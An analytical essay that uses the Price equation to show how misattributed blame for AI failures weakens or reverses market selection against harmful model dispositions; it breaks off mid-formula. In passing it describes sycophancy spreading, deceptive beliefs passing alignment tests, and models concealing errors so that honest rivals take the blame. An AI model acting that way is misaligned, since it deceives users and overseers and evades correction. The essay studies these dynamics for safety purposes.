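# How misattributed failures weaken market selection against harmful AI dispositions

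## What does it mean for a market to select against a harmful AI disposition?

AI companies sell access to models, the trained programs behind chatbots, coding assistants and automated agents. Some models have harmful dispositions, or tendencies, that others lack, such as inventing answers instead of admitting ignorance or deleting a user's files without asking. When a harmful disposition causes losses, customers may switch to a different model, courts may order the developer to pay damages, and regulators may restrict the product. The market selects against the disposition if these reactions reduce the use of models that have it by more than they reduce the use of models without it. The disposition then becomes rarer, whether or not anyone set out to remove it.

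Market selection has the same form as natural selection, and the same mathematics describes both. Its weak point is that the loss each failure causes may fall on the user, on the company that built a product around the model, on a bystander, or on a rival developer whose model had no part in it. Selection against the fault depends on how much of that loss falls on the model responsible.

### Models as a population

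The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that natural selection requires three conditions: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions don't require genes, and the philosophers Boudry and Friederich observe in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that ordinary product markets can meet all three. Competing products differ, most new products descend from earlier ones, and buyers' choices determine which product lines die out and which lead to further versions.

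AI models fit this pattern well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) treats a fine-tuned model (an existing model trained further on new examples) as a child that differs only slightly from its parent, and assumes that developers reuse the data and designs of well-received models more often. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* describes the same loop from the buyer's side, where a customer who is happy with one generation of OpenAI's models buys the next, and the revenue pays for more of whatever succeeded.

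A *disposition*, or trait, is a lasting tendency of a model to act in a certain way. A *lineage* is a model together with the successors and copies that inherit its dispositions. Each lineage has a trait value, z, which in the simplest case is 1 if the lineage has the harmful disposition and 0 if it doesn't. A lineage's *fitness*, w, is the factor by which its number of deployments grows or shrinks in one period. For example, a lineage that grows from 1,000 to 1,100 deployments in a quarter has a fitness of 1.1 for that quarter. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) instead measures fitness by the computing resources that people allocate to a program's descendants.

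Real lineages are messier than the definition. Boudry and Friederich point out that companies borrow heavily from competitors, especially where developers publish their models openly, which mixes the lines of descent and weakens selection somewhat. Boudry's later essay *What Does AI Want?* raises a more basic objection, that a deployed language model has no stake in being copied because its future spread does not depend on how well it deceives anybody. This may well be right about what models want, though selection of the kind described here does not require them to want anything, but it seems too strong as a claim about markets. Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they like to hear, can keep customers and so finance the next version of the model that has the habit, and Marginal Revolution lists it among the features already visible in the data.

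### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits the change in the average value of a trait into two parts. Biologists use it most, but Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, stresses that it applies to any population whose members one can match with their descendants, from alleles to apples in a shop. For lineages of AI models it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄) · Δz]

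Here z̄ is the average trait value and w̄ is the average fitness, both weighted by each lineage's share of all deployments. Δ is the change over one period, Cov is the covariance (a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together), and E is the weighted average. The ratio w/w̄ is relative fitness, which is above 1 for a lineage that gains share and below 1 for one that loses it.

The covariance is the *selection term*. Its value, the *selection differential*, is the change in the average trait that comes from unequal fitness alone. It is positive when lineages with more of the trait tend to grow faster than average, negative when they tend to grow more slowly, and zero when growth and the trait have no linear relation. The second part, the *transmission term*, covers changes within lineages, such as when a developer retrains a successor to drop a bad habit or a successor picks one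 up from a rival's data.

Mann illustrates the two terms, selection and transmission, with apples. A grocer has three apples of quality 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a shopper takes the best one. Average quality rises from 0.5 in the shop to 0.9 in the basket, and the whole increase of 0.4 comes from selection, because no apple changed. If the shopper squeezes every apple before choosing, and each loses 0.05 in quality, the apple in the basket has a quality of 0.85. Selection still contributes 0.4, but transmission contributes minus 0.05, so the total change is 0.35.

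The second term can be large for AI models, because a developer that corrects a fault in the next release changes the trait even if it loses no customers. The calculations below set this term to zero, so every successor behaves as its predecessor did and any change in the average comes from selection.

### A trait that is either present or absent

When z can only be 0 or 1, its average is simply the share of deployments that carry the harmful disposition. Call that share p, and write w₁ for the fitness of harmful lineages and w₀ for the fitness of harmless ones. Average fitness is then

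w̄ = p·w₁ + (1 − p)·w₀

After one period the harmful deployments have multiplied by w₁ and the whole population by w̄, so the new harmful share is p·w₁/w̄. Subtracting the old share gives a change of p(w₁ − w̄)/w̄. Since w̄ is a weighted average of the two fitnesses, w₁ − w̄ equals (1 − p)(w₁ − w₀), and the selection differential becomes

Δp = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / w̄

The sign of the difference in fitness, w₁ − w₀, determines the direction of the change. Dividing by w̄ makes the difference relative to mean fitness, so a gap of 0.08 has a larger effect in a stagnant market than in one where every lineage doubles.

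The factor p(1 − p) is the variance of a trait that takes only the values 0 and 1. It peaks at 0.25 when half the deployments carry the trait and falls towards zero as the share approaches none or all. A market in which 95% of deployments share a harmful disposition therefore changes slowly at first, even if the other 5% have a clear advantage, because most of the alternatives available to customers leaving a harmful model are also harmful. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) reaches a matching result for competing types of AI, with selection taking a long time when the favoured type starts out rare or has only a small advantage.

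### A worked example

Two more quantities determine the fitness of a harmful lineage. The *private benefit*, b, is the fitness a harmful trait adds to its lineage, for instance because a model that skips checks is cheaper to run or a flattering one keeps people talking to it. The *full penalty*, L, is the fitness a harmful lineage would lose if it bore the full consequences of its failures.

Suppose that half of all deployments carry the harmful trait, that fitness without benefit or penalty is 1, that b is 0.02 and that L is 0.10. These numbers are invented to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose also that attribution is perfect, so harmful lineages bear the full penalty and harmless lineages bear none. Harmful lineages then have a fitness of 1 + 0.02 − 0.10 = 0.92, and harmless lineages stay at 1.

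Suppose a market has 1,000 deployments, and the 500 harmful ones fall to 460 while the 500 harmless ones remain. The harmful share drops from 50% to 460/960, or about 47.9%. The formula gives the same drop of about 2.1 percentage points, since 0.25 × (−0.08) / 0.96 is about −0.0208.

| Lineages | Trait value z | Share before | Fitness w | Relative fitness w/w̄ | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
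| Harmful | 1 | 50% | 0.92 | 0.958 | 47.9% |
| Harmless | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.042 | 52.1% |

We can also compute the covariance directly, without the shortcut for two-valued traits. The average of z is 0.5, so harmful lineages are 0.5 above it and harmless lineages are 0.5 below. Average relative fitness is always 1, so harmful lineages are about 0.0417 below it and harmless lineages are about 0.0417 above. Multiplying the two deviations gives about −0.0208 for each group. The covariance is the average of these products over the two halves of the market, which is again −0.0208.

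A two-point drop in one period is small, but it compounds. If the fitnesses stay constant, the ratio of harmful to harmless deployments falls by 8% each period. The harmful share drops below 10% after 27 periods and below 1% after 56. Whether that is fast depends on whether a period is a month or a year, and on how much damage the harmful models do in the meantime.

A falling share does not have to mean fewer harmful deployments, either. If the whole market grows by half in the same period, both fitnesses are multiplied by 1.5. The 500 harmful deployments become 690, the 500 harmless ones become 750, and the harmful share is still 47.9%. Selection has worked against the disposition, but 190 more deployments have it. This case is more realistic for a technology that is still spreading quickly, and it is a reason not to read a negative selection differential as a fall in total harm.

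### Which traits competition favours

Some researchers expect markets to favour harmful dispositions instead. In the best-known version of this argument, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks wrote in 2023 that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions and that competition will then favour selfish ones. He argues that competitive pressure leads companies and governments to adopt whatever works best, and that developers who hold back lose ground. He expects the most effective agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules, since an agent that will break a rule when that helps has more options than a scrupulous one. In the notation used here, Hendrycks expects b to be large and the penalties that actually reach harmful lineages to be small.

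Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions for selection hold but reject Hendrycks's conclusion. They compare AI to domesticated animals. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from reproducing, which is selection by Lewontin's definition but has the opposite outcome from the one Hendrycks fears. They add that breeders have also produced vicious fighting dogs, so domestication doesn't guarantee safety; the result depends on what the people doing the selecting want. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) makes the same argument in a newer dispute with the scientists Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who warn that "evolvable AI" could become dangerous well before it reaches superhuman intelligence. A similar view appears in Marginal Revolution, which describes the consumer market as fairly benign but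 adds that military buyers will pay for models that are good at killing.

The Price equation cannot settle this disagreement because it takes the fitnesses as given and calculates their effect on the average trait. With no penalty, harmful lineages in the example would have a fitness of 1.02, and the same formula would show their share rising from 50% to about 50.5%. Frank (2018) makes the general point in *The Price equation program* that the equation does not by itself calculate how frequencies change.

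*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) applies the equation to the training of small language models, with a model's possible answers as the population in place of companies' products. In one experiment, the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers to arithmetic questions that came with a user's hint. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in later tests, a form of sycophancy that was not part of the reward. The equation's running total matched the measured change to within 0.033. But computing each step required the model's probabilities from after that step, so the paper presents the equation as a way to account for past change, not to forecast it.

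The direction of selection depends on the rule that assigns gains and losses to competitors, and one experiment shows that changing the rule can reverse the outcome. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of twenty AI agents that answered hard arithmetic questions. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each task. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 per answer. When an agent went bankrupt, it left the market and was replaced by a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. The prompts therefore formed lineages in the sense defined above, and bankruptcy and copying made their fitness unequal.

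In one market a wrong answer cost the agent 500 units, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing but agents paid for every token (roughly, a piece of a word) they produced. Accuracy there fell from 37% to 10%, because prompts that forbade the model to show its working saved money but led to more arithmetic errors. No agent knew the rules or received any feedback, so strategy played no part. When Pilgrim and colleagues removed payments and replaced agents at random, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. That change was not statistically significant, but it may have occurred because rewording itself tends to produce more careful prompts, an effect that in Price's terms would belong to transmission.

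The simulation is far simpler than any real market, and its agents never traded with one another. It is useful here because its two markets fined errors differently. In the first, the experimenters automatically fined each agent in full for every error it made, so attribution was perfect by design. In the second, nine in ten errors would have harmed a customer who relied on the answers, and the agents would have borne none of that loss.

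Commercial aviation shows that a real market can come closer to the first arrangement. Boudry and Friederich use it as their main example of competition that made a technology safer. Airlines publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly, and a carrier that lets its standards slip risks its reputation and even its survival. When a Pan Am flight was bombed over Lockerbie in 1988, passengers, investigators and courts all knew whose aircraft it was. The bombing exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and costly legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy.

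The figure of 0.92 in the worked example assumes that kind of knowledge. The full 0.10 comes off a harmful lineage's fitness only if, every time a failure causes a loss, somebody notices the loss, traces it to the right model, and responds in a way that reduces the use of that model and its successors.

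## How does each kind of misattribution change the selection differential?

How a failure affects selection depends on who or what gets blamed for it. Suppose a coding agent deletes a company's customer records because its lineage tends to run destructive commands without asking. If the company blames the model, it may cancel its contract and warn others off, so the lineage loses deployments. If it blames itself, it may restore what it can from backups and renew the contract. If it decides that no AI agent can be trusted, it may drop all of them. And if it was running two developers' models side by side, it may blame the wrong one and keep the one that did the damage.

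### Four destinations for the cost

The *returned share*, a, is the fraction of the full penalty L that falls on the lineage that caused the failure. A *leaked penalty*, with share u, falls outside the population of models, on users, operators or victims. A *shared penalty*, with share s, falls on all lineages alike, as when the managers give up on AI agents altogether. A *misdirected penalty*, with share m, falls only on lineages that lack the trait. The four shares add up to 1, and the penalty for a single failure can be split among all four.

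This calculation assumes that a given loss reduces fitness by the same amount wherever it falls, which isn't always true. A scandal can hurt the whole industry more than it would have hurt a single developer, and a user who loses money and then leaves bears the loss but also passes it back to the developer. Dropping the assumption would change the size of the shares, but each would still enter the calculation in the same way.

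The returned penalty on a harmful lineage is aL. The shared and misdirected penalties are totals that must be divided among the lineages that bear them. A fraction p of deployments is harmful and each causes a loss of L, so the average loss across the whole market is pL per deployment. Every lineage bears a shared penalty of spL. The misdirected penalty averages mpL per deployment across the market, but only the harmless fraction 1 − p bears it, so each harmless lineage loses mpL/(1 − p).

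| Kind of penalty | Borne by each harmful lineage | Borne by each harmless lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | aL | 0 |
| Leaked | 0 | 0 |
| Shared | spL | spL |
| Misdirected | 0 | mLp/(1 − p) |

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the number of harmful deployments for each harmless one. It equals 1 when half the market is harmful and 4 when four-fifths is. In the second case, each harmless deployment is blamed, on average, for the misattributed failures of four harmful ones.

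### Deriving the covariance

Because 1 − z is 1 for harmless lineages and 0 for harmful ones, one equation gives the fitness of both:

w = 1 + bz − aLz − spL − mL · p/(1 − p) · (1 − z)

The leaked share u does not appear, because a leaked penalty changes no lineage's fitness.

To find the covariance of w with z, take the terms one at a time. A quantity that is the same for every lineage has no covariance with anything, so the baseline of 1 and the shared penalty spL both contribute zero. The covariance of z with itself is its variance, p(1 − p), so the private benefit contributes b · p(1 − p) and the returned penalty contributes −aL · p(1 − p). The covariance of 1 − z with z is −p(1 − p). The misdirected penalty has a minus sign of its own, the two cancel, and its contribution is positive. Adding everything up gives

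Cov(w, z) = p(1 − p) · [b − aL + mLp/(1 − p)]

and dividing by mean fitness gives the selection differential:

Δp = p(1 − p) · [b − aL + mLp/(1 − p)] / w̄, where w̄ = 1 + p[b − (a + s + m)L]

The expression in square brackets is the fitness difference, w₁ − w₀. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that the selection term can always be written as a slope multiplied by a variance, where the slope is that of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of fitness against the trait. When the trait is either present or absent, that slope is the difference between the two fitnesses. Misattribution therefore changes the slope but not the variance. Gardner adds that the equation does not assume a straight-line relation between trait and fitness, so it also applies to the many dispositions that vary by degree. If z measured how often a model invents an answer, a penalty that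 fell equally on every lineage would still have no covariance with z.

*Net attribution*, the part of the bracket that attribution controls, is the expected penalty on a harmful lineage minus that on a harmless one, as a fraction of L. Here it equals a − mp/(1 − p). Selection works against the trait only when net attribution exceeds b/L, which is 0.2 in the example.

The next table applies the formula to that example, using its invented values of p = 0.5, b = 0.02 and L = 0.10. Changes are in percentage points over one period.

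| Where the cost lands | Fitness, harmful | Fitness, harmless | Mean fitness | Change in harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All returned | 0.920 | 1.000 | 0.960 | −2.08 |
| a = 0.3, rest leaked | 0.990 | 1.000 | 0.995 | −0.25 |
| a = 0.3, rest shared | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.960 | −0.26 |
| a = 0.1, rest leaked | 1.010 | 1.000 | 1.005 | +0.25 |
| a = 0.3, m = 0.3, rest leaked | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.980 | +0.51 |
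| All leaked | 1.020 | 1.000 | 1.010 | +0.50 |

### Costs that leak out or fall on everybody

If no penalty is misdirected, the fitness difference is b − aL. Neither the leaked share nor the shared one is in it.

Leakage weakens selection by more than it reduces the returned penalty. When a falls from 1 to 0.3, 30% of the penalty is still returned, but the harmful share drops by 0.25 points instead of 2.08, about an eighth as much. This is because the private benefit stays at 0.02 regardless of attribution, so it offsets two-thirds of the returned penalty of 0.03. At a = 0.1, the returned penalty is 0.01, which is less than the benefit, so the trait spreads.

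Leakage was complete in the market where Pilgrim and colleagues charged agents for tokens but never for errors, and the private benefit was large. At one unit per token, the fall in average use from 309 tokens to 160 saved an agent about 150 units per question, more than the 100 it earned for answering. Agents that used fewer tokens also tended to make more errors. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between tokens used and accuracy was 0.82. The comparison with the market that fined errors is not a clean test of leakage, because the fines and the token charge changed together. A market with both would have come closer to b − aL with an intermediate a.

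A shared penalty shrinks the industry with almost no selection against harmful lineages. The table's first and third rows have the same mean fitness, 0.96, so a market of 1,000 deployments shrinks to 960 in both cases. When all the cost returns to harmful lineages, they lose all 40 deployments. When 70% of it is shared, harmful lineages lose 22.5 and harmless ones lose 17.5, and selection is one-eighth as strong. Someone who looked only at the industry's size could not distinguish the two markets, and might well conclude that the second was penalizing AI companies for their own mistakes.

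A shared penalty gives developers a reason to set common standards or press the worst offender to change, but it doesn't guarantee that they will act or succeed. If they do succeed, either retraining makes the trait rarer, which belongs to Price's transmission term, or the value of a rises because the industry gets better at finding culprits.

### How misdirected penalties reverse selection

A misdirected penalty does more harm than a leaked one because it lowers the fitness of the competitors that would otherwise replace the harmful lineages. Leave the private benefit out for a moment. Harmful lineages then lose aL, harmless ones lose mLp/(1 − p), and the trait spreads when the second loss is larger than the first. Rearranging that condition gives

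p > a/(a + m)

If the returned share (a) and the misdirected share (m) are equal, selection reverses once more than half the market has the trait. If a is 0.3 and m is 0.1, selection reverses once more than 75% of the market has it.

When the private benefit is restored, the threshold becomes (aL − b)/(aL − b + mL), as long as aL is greater than b. For a = 0.3 and m = 0.3, that is 0.01/0.04, or 25%. The following table shows the same market at different starting points.

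| Harmful share now | Penalty on each harmless lineage | w₁ − w₀ | Change in harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003 | −0.007 | −0.06 |
| 25% | 0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.030 | +0.020 | +0.51 |
| 75% | 0.090 | +0.080 | +1.55 |
| 90% | 0.270 | +0.260 | +2.43 |

Below 25% the trait slowly dies out, and above 25% it takes over at an increasing rate. Two markets with identical customers, courts and regulators could therefore end up in opposite states because they started on different sides of this threshold. A bad habit that appears in one developer's model starts below it. If most developers adopt the same training method and it gives all their models the same bad habit, the habit starts above the threshold, and blame assigned with this level of accuracy helps it spread.

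Biologists study a close relative of this process under the name of spite, meaning behaviour that harms both the animal performing it and others. Such behaviour can evolve only if Hamilton's rule holds: −C + RB > 0, where C is the cost to the actor, B is the effect on the recipient (negative for harm), and R is the genetic relatedness between them. Since C is positive and B negative, R has to be negative too. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, discuss a version of R measured against the whole population, (Q₁ − Q̄)/(1 − Q̄). Here Q₁ is the chance that a victim shares the actor's gene and Q̄ is the chance that a random member of the population does. If victims never carry the trait, Q₁ is 0 and Q̄ is p, so R is −p/(1 − p). Now put in the market's values. The trait costs its own lineage aL −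 b and does harm of −mL to others, and Hamilton's rule becomes

−(aL − b) + mLp/(1 − p) > 0

which is the bracket from the covariance again. A harmful lineage whose rivals take the blame is in the position of an animal that harms only non-relatives.

Patel and colleagues' main result is that harm falling on others at random can't favour a trait that reduces its carrier's fitness, because the carrier's relatedness to the victims is then zero. Shared penalties drop out of the fitness difference for the same reason. In a small population, however, an actor that harms everyone except itself gains from the reduced competition, and its relatedness to the victims, measured against the whole population, is −1/(N − 1), where N is the number of individuals. Patel and colleagues classify this behaviour as selfish rather than spiteful, but both ways of counting give the same direction of selection.

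AI has few large developers, so this small-number effect could matter. Take eight lineages of equal size, four of them harmful, with a = 0.3. Suppose each harmful lineage's developer hides the source of its failures well enough that the remaining 0.07 of the penalty falls evenly on the other seven lineages, at 0.01 each. A harmful lineage then receives 0.03 from the other three harmful lineages, and a harmless one receives 0.04 from all four. After including the harmful lineages' returned penalty and private benefit, both kinds have a fitness of 0.96, and selection stops. With twenty lineages the harmful trait declines, but with six it spreads, even though nobody has singled out the harmless models for blame.

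The formula becomes unreliable when nearly every lineage is harmful. It divides a fixed amount of misplaced blame among fewer and fewer harmless lineages, and above a harmful share of about 97% it would take away more fitness than they have. An experiment with bacteria suggests what happens instead. Inglis, Brown and Buckling (2012), in *SPITE VERSUS CHEATS*, grew a strain of *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* that makes a toxin and is immune to it, together with a strain that the toxin kills. They started the toxin-maker at shares between 0.1% and 99.9% and counted both strains after 96 hours. Making the toxin helped most at intermediate shares. When toxin-makers were rare, other bacteria took most of the resources they freed, and when they were common, there were few victims left. The formula also gives misdirected blame little effect when the harmful trait is rare. When the trait is very common,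 the experiment is probably the better guide, since users and investigators would run out of plausible wrong suspects. The 2.43 points in the table's last row should therefore be treated with caution.

### Blaming the wrong model at random

Not every wrong accusation is misdirected in this sense, and a dispute in the economics of crime helps to explain why. Economists ask whether convicting the wrong people weakens deterrence, which in their models depends on the difference between the payoffs of committing a crime and obeying the law. That difference plays the same role as the fitness difference here. According to *In dubio pro reo* (Nicita and Rizzolli, 2014), Png (1986) was the first to show that wrongful convictions do weaken deterrence. Acquitting the guilty raises the payoff of crime, convicting the innocent lowers the payoff of obedience, and the two errors weaken deterrence equally.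 The fitness difference has the same symmetry, since reducing the penalty on each harmful lineage by 0.01 raises w₁ − w₀ by 0.01, and so does increasing the penalty on each harmless lineage by 0.01.

Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that this treats two kinds of mistake as one. A court may mistake an innocent act for a crime, or it may convict the wrong person of a real crime. Committing a crime does not protect anybody from the second mistake, because a burglar can still go to prison for someone else's burglary. The risk of mistaken identity is therefore a shared penalty in the terms used here. It falls on the guilty and the innocent alike, so it need not change the difference in their expected punishment.

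Garoupa and Rizzolli (2012) replied that Lando had overlooked the actual offender, who goes free whenever a court convicts someone else of the crime. They concluded that wrongful convictions generally lower deterrence.

The four shares are consistent with both arguments. Lando is right that s drops out of the fitness difference. But the shares add up to 1, so blame that goes to a random model doesn't go to the culprit, which lowers a. Suppose investigators identify the right model in 30% of failures and otherwise pick one at random from the whole market. The decline is then 0.26 points (the table's third row). If they left the other 70% unattributed, it would be 0.25. Random accusation therefore has about the same effect on selection as no accusation, but it hurts harmless developers much more.

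Wrong blame becomes misdirected to the extent that it falls disproportionately on models without the trait. That could happen if the disposition affects the evidence. A model that conceals its errors leaves less for an investigator to find, while one that reports its mistakes provides evidence against itself. If both work in the same system, the honest one may be easier to blame. This is plausible but not well documented, and ordinary accuracy figures would not reveal it. *Who&When*, a benchmark of failures in systems made of several AI agents, tests whether a method can name the agent responsible. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that direct screening by a language model named the right agent in about 53% of the hand-crafted cases and 42% of the automatically generated ones. These scores count every wrong name alike, but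 the effect on selection depends on whether the wrongly named agents had the same fault as the culprit.

The ratio p/(1 − p) also has a counterpart in the legal literature. Obidzinski and Oytana (2019) analyse cases in which one person is punished for another's crime, and note that every crime then harms others by raising the expected number of such errors. Criminals ignore that harm, so the model ends with too many crimes. Each additional harmful deployment likewise raises the penalty on the harmless ones. But penalties affect crime in the model only if would-be criminals foresee them, whereas selection acts through the penalties that actually arrive and would operate even if no developer thought about them.

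### Penalties that vary by chance

All these calculations use average penalties, but real penalties are uneven. A returned share of 0.3 might mean that every harmful lineage loses 0.03 each period. It might also mean that each lineage has a 10% chance per period of losing 0.30 in a scandal and otherwise loses nothing, which gives the same expected penalty.

*Chance variation* means differences in realised penalties that are unrelated to the trait. Each lineage's relative fitness is its expected value plus a deviation due to luck, so the covariance of fitness with z is the sum of a covariance for the expected value and a covariance for luck. In any single period the luck covariance can be positive or negative, because harmful lineages may happen to be luckier or unluckier than harmless ones. It averages to zero over all possible outcomes if luck is independent of the trait. Gardner gives the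 general form of this result, in which the expected selection term is the covariance of the trait with expected relative fitness.

Individual outcomes can still differ greatly from the average. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues removed two of the twenty agents at random each round, no prompt had an advantage. Yet after 25 rounds, an average of only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages still had descendants, and the largest made up 32% of the population. Any quirk in that founder's prompt that survived the rewording would have become far more common by chance.

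The expected differential does change slightly, because the shares depend on mean fitness, which is subject to chance. Rice (2008) derives the corrections in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*. Variation in mean fitness amplifies selection a little. Populations also tend to shift towards traits whose carriers have less variable fitness, and towards traits whose carriers occasionally do very well by chance. If individuals' fortunes are independent, the correction for variance is divided by the population size. In the scandal example, with twenty equal lineages, half of them harmful, this correction is about 0.01 points, compared with a selection differential of −0.25. It works against the harmful trait because scandals make its carriers' growth more erratic.

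When luck affects all carriers of the trait together, the correction no longer shrinks with the number of lineages. Suppose journalists occasionally expose a practice common to all the harmful models, causing a scandal that affects every one of them. In nine periods out of ten there is no scandal, harmful fitness is 1.02, and the harmful share rises from 50% to 50.5%. In the tenth, harmful fitness is 0.72 and the share falls from 50% to 41.9%. The average is 49.63%, a drop of 0.37 points, compared with 0.25 when the same expected penalty is spread evenly across periods. The drop is larger because a bad period shrinks the whole market, so harmful lineages lose more share than the average penalty would imply.

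Events tend to affect copies of one model together and in the same way. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, illustrate the consequences with a lineage whose copies all face the same choice in each generation. The environment rewards completing the task in 80% of generations and obeying a rule of conduct in the other 20%, and copies that choose wrongly leave no successors. A copy that always completes the task succeeds 80% of the time, but a lineage made up entirely of such copies goes extinct the first time obeying the rule is rewarded. In the lineage that grows fastest in the long run, 80% of copies complete the task and 20% obey the rule, even though a copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average. So a million deployments of one model are not a million independent draws. How well luck averages out depends more on the number of lineages, which makes chance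 variation a serious concern in a market with few developers.

"Attribution noise" can therefore mean that penalties are lost or that they vary randomly. Lost penalties shrink the expected differential. If 70% of the penalty is lost in every period, observing more failures or waiting longer will not restore it. Random variation leaves the expected differential nearly unchanged but makes the result in any one period less predictable, and its effects tend to cancel over many independent failures. Most real enforcement has both problems. For example, a regulator that fines the right developer in full for three in ten failures, chosen at random, loses 70% of the expected penalty and makes the remaining 30% uncertain.

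Eicher's simulations show how persistent the first problem can be. They select models by their score on an alignment test that is only partly correlated with the true value of the models' beliefs. Deceptive beliefs are those that score well but do harm. Averaged over 50 runs per setting, their share fell from about 35% to zero as the correlation rose from 0 to 1. Stricter selection mostly changed how fast the population settled, and the deceptive share stayed between 19% and 21%. The errors never average out because each belief keeps the same misleading score from one generation to the next.

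## How strong must attribution be for selection to work?

Suppose a regulator fines the right developer for three failures in ten and nobody for the rest. A harmful trait still declines if it earns its lineage less than three-tenths of what the fines would total if every failure were attributed correctly, but it spreads if it earns more.

### The break-even condition

The expected penalties on harmful and harmless lineages differ by nL, where n is net attribution, so the fitness difference w₁ − w₀ is b − nL. The trait declines only if this is negative, which requires

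n > b/L

The ratio b/L is the *break-even attribution*, which is 0.2 in the illustrative example. This ratio determines the direction of selection, while the sizes of b and L determine its speed. Dividing both by ten would leave the ratio at 0.2 but slow selection about tenfold.

A returned share of 0.2 is harder to reach than it sounds because three steps must all succeed: noticing the loss, tracing it and responding to it. If each step succeeds 60% of the time, independently of the others, the returned share is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216, and the trait slowly declines. At 58% per step, the share falls to 0.195 and the trait spreads.

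False accusations raise the returned share needed for selection to work. Since n equals a − mp/(1 − p), that share must exceed b/L + mp/(1 − p). In the example, if a tenth of the penalty falls on harmless lineages alone, the returned share must exceed 0.3 when half the market is harmful and 0.6 when four-fifths is. Statisticians call a hit rate minus a false-alarm rate Youden's index, which also matters when models learn from faulty feedback.

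Selection is weak when net attribution, n, barely exceeds the threshold, b/L, because the fitness difference is proportional to the surplus, n − b/L. In the example, the surplus is 0.8 with perfect attribution but only 0.1 with a net attribution of 0.3, which explains the eightfold weakening found earlier. Keeping half the full fitness difference would take a net attribution of 0.6.

### Traits that pay and traits that don't

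Some harmful dispositions are more profitable than others, so the same courts and customers can drive out one and let another spread. In the next table, only the private benefit varies. L is fixed at 0.10 and net attribution at 0.3, the rest of the penalty leaks, and half the market starts out harmful.

| Private benefit b | Break-even attribution | w₁ − w₀ | Change in harmful share (points) | Periods until the share is below 10% |
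|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.02 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −1.28 | 43 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.76 | 73 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.25 | 219 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | +0.02 | +0.50 | never |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | +0.09 | +2.15 | never |

A trait with a negative benefit, such as a habit of wasting computing time, puts its own lineage at a disadvantage even when nobody punishes the harm. It declines without any attribution, and can decline even if harmless lineages get somewhat more of the blame than harmful ones.

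A malfunction that neither saves money nor pleases anyone has a benefit of zero, so any net attribution above zero is enough for selection to work against it. Selection may still be very slow. With a net attribution of 0.05, the harmful share would take about 440 periods to fall from 50% to 10%, compared with 27 under perfect attribution and the example's usual benefit of 0.02.

Flattering users or skipping costly checks, by contrast, can raise revenue or cut expenses in every period, including the many without failures. Selection works against these habits only if the penalty that reaches the responsible lineage exceeds this benefit. In the last row, the benefit exceeds the full penalty, so the trait would spread even if every failure were attributed to the right lineage. Stopping it would require a smaller benefit or a larger penalty.

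After many periods at a net attribution of 0.3, traits with a break-even below 0.3 should be rare and those with a higher break-even common. The faults that disappear are mostly those that never made money, so a steady fall in crashes and obvious blunders is weak evidence that the market can also remove a profitable harmful habit.

### The same rule in games of reputation

Biologists found the same inequality while studying why people help strangers who can never return the favour. One explanation, *indirect reciprocity*, is that helpers earn a good reputation and others prefer to help those who have one. In the standard model, two strangers meet once, and one of them can give up an amount k so that the other gains a larger amount v. *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) showed that this kind of help is stable only if the probability of knowing the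 other person's reputation exceeds k/v.

The ratio k/v follows from a short calculation. Suppose people help everyone except those they know to be non-helpers, and let q be the probability that they know a non-helper is one. Over one turn as giver and one as receiver, a helper nets v − k. A non-helper gives up nothing but receives help only from people who don't know, which is worth (1 − q)v on average. Helping does better when v − k > (1 − q)v, which simplifies to q > k/v.

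The payoff a person keeps by not helping corresponds to the private benefit b, and the help they lose when others know they didn't help corresponds to the full penalty L. If helping lowers a person's payoff by 0.02 and being helped raises it by 0.10, people must know a stranger's reputation more than 20% of the time.

In this version nobody mistakes a helper for a non-helper. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out what happens when people do make such mistakes. Their general condition for helping is that the difference it makes to the chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-term value of that reputation, must exceed the cost. Under Stern Judging, a rule that approves of helping the good and of refusing the bad, the condition becomes

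(1 − 2μ)(1 − μₑ)(1 − ε) > k/v

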